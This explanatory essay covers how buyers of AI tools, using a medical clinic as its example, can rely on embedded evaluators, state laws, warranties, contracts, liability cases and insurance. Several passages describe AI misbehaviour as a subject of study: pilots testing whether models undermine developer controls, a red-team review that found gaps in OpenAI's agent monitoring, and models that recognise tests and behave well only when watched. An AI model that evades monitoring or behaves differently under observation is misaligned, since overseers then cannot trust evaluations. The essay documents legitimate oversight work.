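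METR had less freedom under its earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers who want to publish may choose milder words from the start.

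METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up is the most detailed result of the closer access so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

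METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The study prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested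 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was not false, but readers could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to an early warning threshold. This mattered because Anthropic uses these thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed such a threshold.

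The redactions are the main weakness. The terms were broader than "narrow" suggests. They let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the study of its research speed, and it removed most of the best evidence. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that another expert might have interpreted much of the hidden evidence differently.

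### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including the principle that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each a separate task.

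Apollo Research's pilot is the longest of those with a stated length. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining OpenAI's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened when OpenAI used the models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

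METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. Outside buyers will probably learn less from Goodfire than from the other three evaluators.

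Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, with no fixed end date announced | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents |
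| Payment | None for the study of research speed, apart from free use of models | None, apart from computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request them, and Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |
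| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | It ends after six weeks, though both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but the clinic might keep relying on the model without knowing about the fault.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for OpenAI to refuse without a good reason. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. So at least one body with some power over OpenAI will see the results on internal models that the public can't see.

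Under unusual terms, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes the group as saying that if OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo Research can report this and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also exclude a true account from an employee who has no documents to prove it.

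Several researchers told NPR that this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

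Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, but he is glad that credible evaluators are doing useful work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily. Both points seem right. A buyer should judge the reports by the access the assessors got rather than by what Altman promised in September.

The Transluce pilot is close to AAL-1 as Brundage and colleagues define it. METR's work at Anthropic has the length and depth of access of AAL-2, but its most detailed study examined the speed of research, not the company's safety as a whole.

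### What closer access has found

In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

Customers could not have found these gaps, because the monitoring system is not part of any product. Questioning ChatGPT would not have revealed it, and neither a leaderboard nor a SOC 2 report would normally cover it. The review is therefore good evidence that letting outside evaluators in can uncover real problems and get them fixed, though it doesn't show what share of the problems they found. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors, which could show whether the changes worked.

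Evaluators can also compare companies if several give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version. A company could have withheld details that made it look bad, but it would have had more trouble hiding that the others had disclosed theirs.

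### What state laws require

These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but earlier voluntary commitments to the White House were hard for outsiders to check.

Laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish information about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for such reports. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

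Brundage and colleagues found that both laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems. Neither covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An audit could show the clinic whether a developer did what it promised in its published framework. A developer could also no longer avoid scrutiny by letting a voluntary agreement lapse.

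The law's effect will depend largely on how Illinois applies it. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that an audit requirement does little if the authorities rarely check compliance, and Gujarat's suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. One audit a year is also infrequent for this industry. If a developer released a new model every two months, then for at least ten months of the year the auditor would not have seen its newest model. The auditor's findings about the company's procedures would probably stay accurate for longer.

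### Objections and replies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic can't take away.

Six people can't watch a whole AI company, and few people have the skills to join them. Money seems to be less of a problem, at least for METR. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for about 70 AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' rough price of $1 million each. But METR has many other projects, and money can't quickly produce people who understand how frontier models are trained. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also save scarce experts from starting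 again at each company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses payment, so it lacks the motive for leniency that auditors have when the audited company pays them, but friendship or the wish to be invited back could still make its staff lenient.

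METR's experience with Anthropic offers some reassurance that outside evaluators can criticize a company without losing access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research in May 2026 and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later, METR was working inside the company with more access than before. This one case can't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major product launch, when there would be much more pressure to soften the finding.

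Developers have some reason to keep their outside evaluators, because expelling them would attract bad publicity. But if few customers left after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, which was front-page news, even fewer would probably leave over a cancelled evaluation contract. Evaluators would depend less on developers' goodwill if the law imposed duties like those in Illinois, or if large buyers insisted on evaluations.

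Findings also go out of date. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. Evaluators who stay inside a company can update their findings faster than those who come in for each release. Brundage and colleagues want a review of the company's safety culture once or twice a year, a review of each major release, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes daily.

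Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. If a model misbehaved in one task in 1,000, evaluators running 3,000 test tasks would have about a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in them, the chance would fall to about 26%. Evaluators inside the company can partly get around this by reading records of the model's ordinary work, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI. A model that suspects someone reads those records might behave well there too, which is one reason Apollo Research will also study what training rewarded.

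Finally, companies may gain more from an evaluator's name than from its findings. A developer could advertise that METR works in its offices, and customers might take this as approval. Gyges considers Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The comparison does make the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR can only publish. Evaluators' best defence is to publish the limits of their own work, though this helps only people who read past the announcement. Apollo Research calls its right to publish those limits an essential part of its agreement.

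### What a buyer can infer

The clinic can learn about a developer from a report by evaluators working inside it, but very little about the clinic's own note-taking tool. None of OpenAI's four assessors is measuring how often a model leaves a drug allergy out of a medical note. They also can't see what the vendor does, though the vendor writes the model's instructions and may keep the recordings. A finding that OpenAI's models don't undermine the company's controls is good news for the clinic and everyone else, but doctors would still need to check their notes for missing allergies.

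A clean report should be more reassuring the more likely the evaluators were to find any serious fault. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has such a fault. If evaluators would find and report half of these faults, a clean report should lower the clinic's estimate to about 5%. If their access was so narrow that they would find only one in five, a clean report should lower it only to about 8%.

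Criticism from outside evaluators usually deserves more weight than their praise. A company that can redact evidence and time its fixes before publication can make an evaluator's report look better, and has hardly any reason to make it look worse. When METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, readers could be fairly confident that METR had found real weaknesses.

The clinic can use such a report without following the technical argument. It can check the date, which models the evaluators examined, what access the company refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions. Its vendor should be able to say whether the model that writes the clinic's notes was among those examined. The Transluce pilot's published results will at least be about models that OpenAI has released.

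## Contracts, liability and insurance as substitutes for checking

A clinic that can't judge its note-taking tool beforehand may still be able to make the vendor pay if the tool fails. Liability, a legal duty to bear the loss, can come from a contract or from general law. In the laboratory market for credence goods, liability protected buyers far better than reputation did. To recover its loss, however, the clinic would have to notice the failure and prove who caused it, and the responsible company would need enough money to pay.

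### How a warranty can reveal quality

A warranty is a promise about a product, often with compensation if the product falls short. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two vendors' tools. One has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a year and the other is almost certain to have one, but the clinic can't tell which is which. A warranty that pays the clinic $10,000 after a failure would cost the reliable vendor an average of $1,000 a year and the unreliable one about $10,000. If clinics will pay $5,000 more for a tool with the warranty, the reliable vendor would gain an average of $4,000 by offering it and the unreliable one would lose about $5,000. Only the reliable vendor will offer it, so the clinic can tell which tool is better without testing either.

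Economists call this signalling. Let *W* be the payout, *f*₁ and *f*₂ the reliable and unreliable vendors' yearly chances of failure, and *s* the share of failures the clinic can prove. The warranty separates the two vendors if

*s* × *f*₁ × *W* < price increase < *s* × *f*₂ × *W*.

In the example, *s* has to be more than 50%. If the clinic could prove only 30% of failures, the warranty would cost the unreliable vendor $3,000, and both vendors would offer it. Raising the payout to $40,000 would again deter the unreliable vendor, because the warranty would cost it $12,000, compared with $1,200 for the reliable vendor. But an unreliable vendor that didn't have $40,000 could offer the warranty anyway and go bankrupt if it had to pay.

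As with hardware attestation, the lack of a warranty is weak evidence against a vendor as long as few vendors offer one. If half of all vendors are reliable, and the 17% that offer a warranty are all reliable, then a vendor without one still has about a 40% chance of being reliable.

Warranties can also make buyers careless, since a clinic that expects compensation has less reason to read its notes. Vendors protect themselves by making the customer responsible for checking. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. A clinic that accepts a similar term and then stops checking may weaken its claim for compensation.

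### What AI contracts promise

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with online software contracts in general, using data from early 2025 or before. Mack heads TermScout, the contract-rating company that supplied the data. The paper does not say how many AI contracts the comparison covers.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software in general |
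|---|---|---|
| Limits what the vendor has to pay | 88% | 81% |
| Limits what the customer has to pay | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obeying all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use customers' data for more than providing the service | 92% | 63% |

Given the figures in the first two rows, at least half of the AI contracts must limit the vendor's liability but not the customer's. Only a third of AI vendors offered an intellectual property indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if someone else sues over, for instance, copied text in the model's output.

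Contracts often limit the provider's liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2025 business terms did so, though Anthropic also promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over the model's output, with exceptions such as output the customer had altered. OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever was greater.

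Suppose the clinic pays its vendor $10,000 a year, and a missing allergy leads to an injury that costs $500,000. If the vendor's liability is limited to one year's fees, the clinic or its insurer would have to pay the other $490,000. The limit also gives the vendor less reason to prevent the injury. If $1,000 of extra testing would lower the chance of such an injury by one percentage point, it would prevent an average of $5,000 in harm but reduce the vendor's average liability by only $100.

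Some limit makes sense. A vendor with 1,000 such clinics earns $10 million a year, and a faulty update that caused 100 of these injuries would cost $50 million. Without a limit, the vendor would have to charge much more, or it might go out of business before paying everyone. It also can't recover much from the model's developer. If it paid the developer $300,000 for the model that year under similar terms, it could get back at most that amount.

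ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, lists audit rights, disclosure of AI use and rules on managing changes among the clauses becoming standard. It lists accuracy warranties, liability for invented output and indemnities for training data as still disputed. Vendors seem more willing to commit to procedures than to pay for wrong answers.

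Audit rights could help the clinic check what it can't observe, such as whether the vendor deletes recordings. Suppose keeping the recordings is worth $2,000 a year to the vendor and an audit has a 10% chance of catching it. The penalty then has to exceed $20,000 to make keeping them unprofitable. If the contract limits liability to $10,000, the audit needs more than a 20% chance of catching the vendor. A clinic that negotiates an audit right should therefore also ask for a higher liability limit for breaking the promise to delete recordings.

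With notice of model changes, the clinic knows when to repeat its own tests. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, but the clinic learns of the retirement only if its vendor passes the notice on. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's advice to company boards, warns that vendors may add AI to a service the customer already uses without triggering a new review or negotiation. The clinic's contract might then contain no terms about AI.

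### When the company using the AI has to pay

A customer who gets a wrong answer from a company's chatbot usually has no contract with the chatbot's developer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline itself to pay. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

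Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt could therefore reasonably trust the chatbot without checking, and the airline had to bear the loss.

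The loss was C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had saved a screenshot and argued the case without a lawyer, and the decision came 15 months after the flights. Many people would have given up on a claim that small. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. The airline claimed that its fare terms protected it but never produced them.

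Regulators also hold companies legally responsible for AI they bought from someone else, even though the vendor controls the technology and the contract may give the buyer little right to inspect it. Cleary Gottlieb cites the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which the agency accused of failing to properly test and monitor a vendor's AI system.

### Mobley v. Workday

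Vendors may share that responsibility. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and says they all turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its AI discriminated by race, age and disability.

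In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that US discrimination law covers employers and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. Lin had asked Workday to consider a vendor that knew its tool rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college but didn't tell the employers who bought it. The employers wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. A buyer who can't inspect a model is in the same position as those employers, and under Lin's reasoning the vendor can be liable for what it knows and the buyer does not.

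In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools consider only qualifications. Lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* say that under the ruling Workday could be responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers would be liable under California law. They also advise employers not to assume that the vendor's liability replaces their own.

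No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Judge Lin on 10 November to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them, and that employers choose which features to use and whom to reject. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

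Workday also points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end that way anyway, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether the feature made rejection more likely. If those employers are typical, someone who applied to ten of them at random had about an 87% chance of reaching at least one with a disputed feature. That applicant could be fairly sure they had encountered the AI but would not know which rejection it had influenced.

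The dispute about grouping the claims matters because few applicants could afford to investigate alone. Reuters notes in the Claims Journal article that hiring software has led to little litigation, perhaps because applicants often don't know an employer used it. If Lin splits up the group, Workday may face far fewer claims even if its software did discriminate.

### Penalties for false accuracy claims

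Government agencies can act against a vendor's advertising without tracing harm to a particular buyer. The most relevant case for the clinic is Pieces Technologies, whose AI drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over the company's claim that its "severe hallucination rate" was below one in 100,000. The office had concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals.

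A hospital could hardly have checked the claim. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, this would have taken 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so the company had enough material for such a review. But the result would have depended on what Pieces counted as severe.

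The settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denies wrongdoing, stands by its error rate and says the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one. It may give future buyers better information, but it paid nothing to hospitals that relied on the old figures.

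Some false claims are much easier to test. Workado advertised that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* reports that the software was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic writing. A customer could have discovered the problem by testing it on ten texts of known origin, because a tool that is right 53% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting nine or more correct. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order barring Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

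An FTC order can let customers out of a contract as well as change a company's advertising. The order against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, gave some schools 60 days to cancel, according to Everything-PR. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two partners over "Active Listening", an advertising product they had sold to small businesses as an AI system. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* describes the supposed AI listening as fake.

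The FTC has cut back on cases over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about their products (Holland & Knight, 2026). For example, it had acted against Rytr because the company's writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but it set that order aside in December 2025, as Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports. A vendor that publishes a false error rate therefore runs a greater risk of an FTC case than one with an equally bad product that publishes none. This makes published figures somewhat more believable, but it may also discourage vendors from publishing any.

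### What insurers check and what they exclude

An insurer that has to pay for AI failures has a reason to find out how likely they are. It could also let a small vendor that can't risk a $10,000 payout offer the warranty in the earlier example. If the insurer can tell the two vendors apart, it can charge the reliable one slightly more than $1,000 and the unreliable one slightly more than $10,000, and again only the reliable one will offer the warranty. If it can't tell them apart and expects equal numbers of each, it has to charge both at least $5,500. The warranty raises the price by only $5,000, so neither vendor would buy the insurance.

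ZwillGen's *No More “Trust Me, Bro”* (2025), a law firm's forecast for 2026, says that insurers covering cyberattacks and technology companies' mistakes increasingly ask how a company tests its AI before release, monitors it afterwards, and tests changes before they go live. They also ask when a person reviews the output and what controls the company has over other companies' models, including whether the developer keeps customers' data. ZwillGen expects premiums to depend on whether companies can prove these controls exist. The firm advises companies on such matters, so it has an interest in saying this.

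These questions are mostly about procedures, as in a security audit. A few insurers also tie their cover to measured performance. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. It examines a model before agreeing on a level of performance the model must reach. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI product performs worse than it did when first assessed. Insurance for AI agents certified under AIUC-1 also depends on tests.

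The clinic could learn more from this sort of cover than from a general liability policy, because an insurer that misjudges the tool loses its own money. The clinic would still need to know which version and task the insurer tested, and what drop in performance triggers a payment. If the policy pays only when overall accuracy falls below 95%, one missing allergy in 10,000 notes will not trigger a payment.

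Other insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by many US insurers, introduced optional forms for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies. One excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, another excludes only harms such as defamation, and a third applies to liability for products and completed work. Late in 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that point. Berkley's wording was especially broad and could exclude claims from any actual or alleged use of AI. A clinic with liability insurance could therefore have no cover for claims involving the AI tool that writes its notes.

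One reason for insurers to be cautious is that many of their customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It will pay $1 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, there will usually be between 4 and 17 of them, so the insurer will seldom pay more than $1.7 million. But if all the clinics use one model and a single faulty update would cause the loss at every clinic, the insurer pays nothing in most years and has a 1% chance each year of paying $100 million. The average is the same, but a $100 million payout could bankrupt the insurer.

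Insurers also have little past experience on which to base their prices. Car insurers have decades of claims, but there seems to be no comparable public record for AI failures. Insurers probably record some AI losses as ordinary claims for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, without noting that AI was involved. Until more data exist, a high premium may reflect the insurer's uncertainty as much as the quality of the product.

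### Large buyers and bank supervisors

A clinic has almost no power to change a vendor's contract, but it may benefit if a much larger customer changes the terms. The US government buys so much AI that developers find its terms hard to ignore. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on the large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires contracts to include two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must also obtain documents such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits, along with a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

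The executive order behind the memorandum also directed agencies to make vendors pay for removing a model if its contract ends because the vendor broke these terms. This shifts a real loss to the seller, and a developer that writes better documentation for the government may well give it to other customers too. However, judging whether a model is ideologically neutral is much harder than counting missing allergies, and the government's priorities may not match the clinic's. A large buyer can also use its power to demand fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

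Banks have more experience than most buyers with models they can't fully inspect. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance telling banks to test the models they bought as well as the ones they built, and saying that vendors should supply test results and explain their products' limitations. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They withdrew other documents the same day, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

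The new guidance accepts that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods. It still says that sound practice is for the bank to check the models it buys or hire someone to do so. The bank should learn what it can about a model's design and data, then keep comparing its predictions with what happened. For example, if a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting and 60 of them default, the bank knows the model is wrong without seeing its code.

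But banks now face less pressure to do this. The Federal Reserve says supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. A bank therefore has detailed advice on how to check a credit scoring model it buys, but hardly any on how to check a tool like the clinic's.

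### Losses that nobody pays for

Liability works poorly when it is hard to establish who caused the harm. Suppose patients' recordings leak, and either the vendor, the cloud company or the developer is at fault, with equal probability. In a civil case like Moffatt's, the person suing has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. The clinic could lose against each company even if it were certain that one of them was at fault, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being responsible. The clinic could avoid this with a contract that makes the vendor liable for its suppliers' leaks as well as its own.

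The responsible company may also be unable to pay. In March 2026, the FTC settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds. CFO Dive reports that the judgment was for $18 million, but that Air AI's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more.

Even a wealthy developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. If it has $1 billion and there is a 1% chance per year that its model causes $10 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the danger would be worth it for society but not for the developer. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if an insurer were willing to cover a loss that large.

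Contracts also do little for people who never signed one. Mobley had no contract with Workday, and his case depends on discrimination laws that apply regardless of what Workday and the employers agreed. In the clinic, the limit on the vendor's liability would not normally bind an injured patient, who could try to sue the vendor for the full $500,000. But the patient would first have to find out that software had written the note and left out the allergy.
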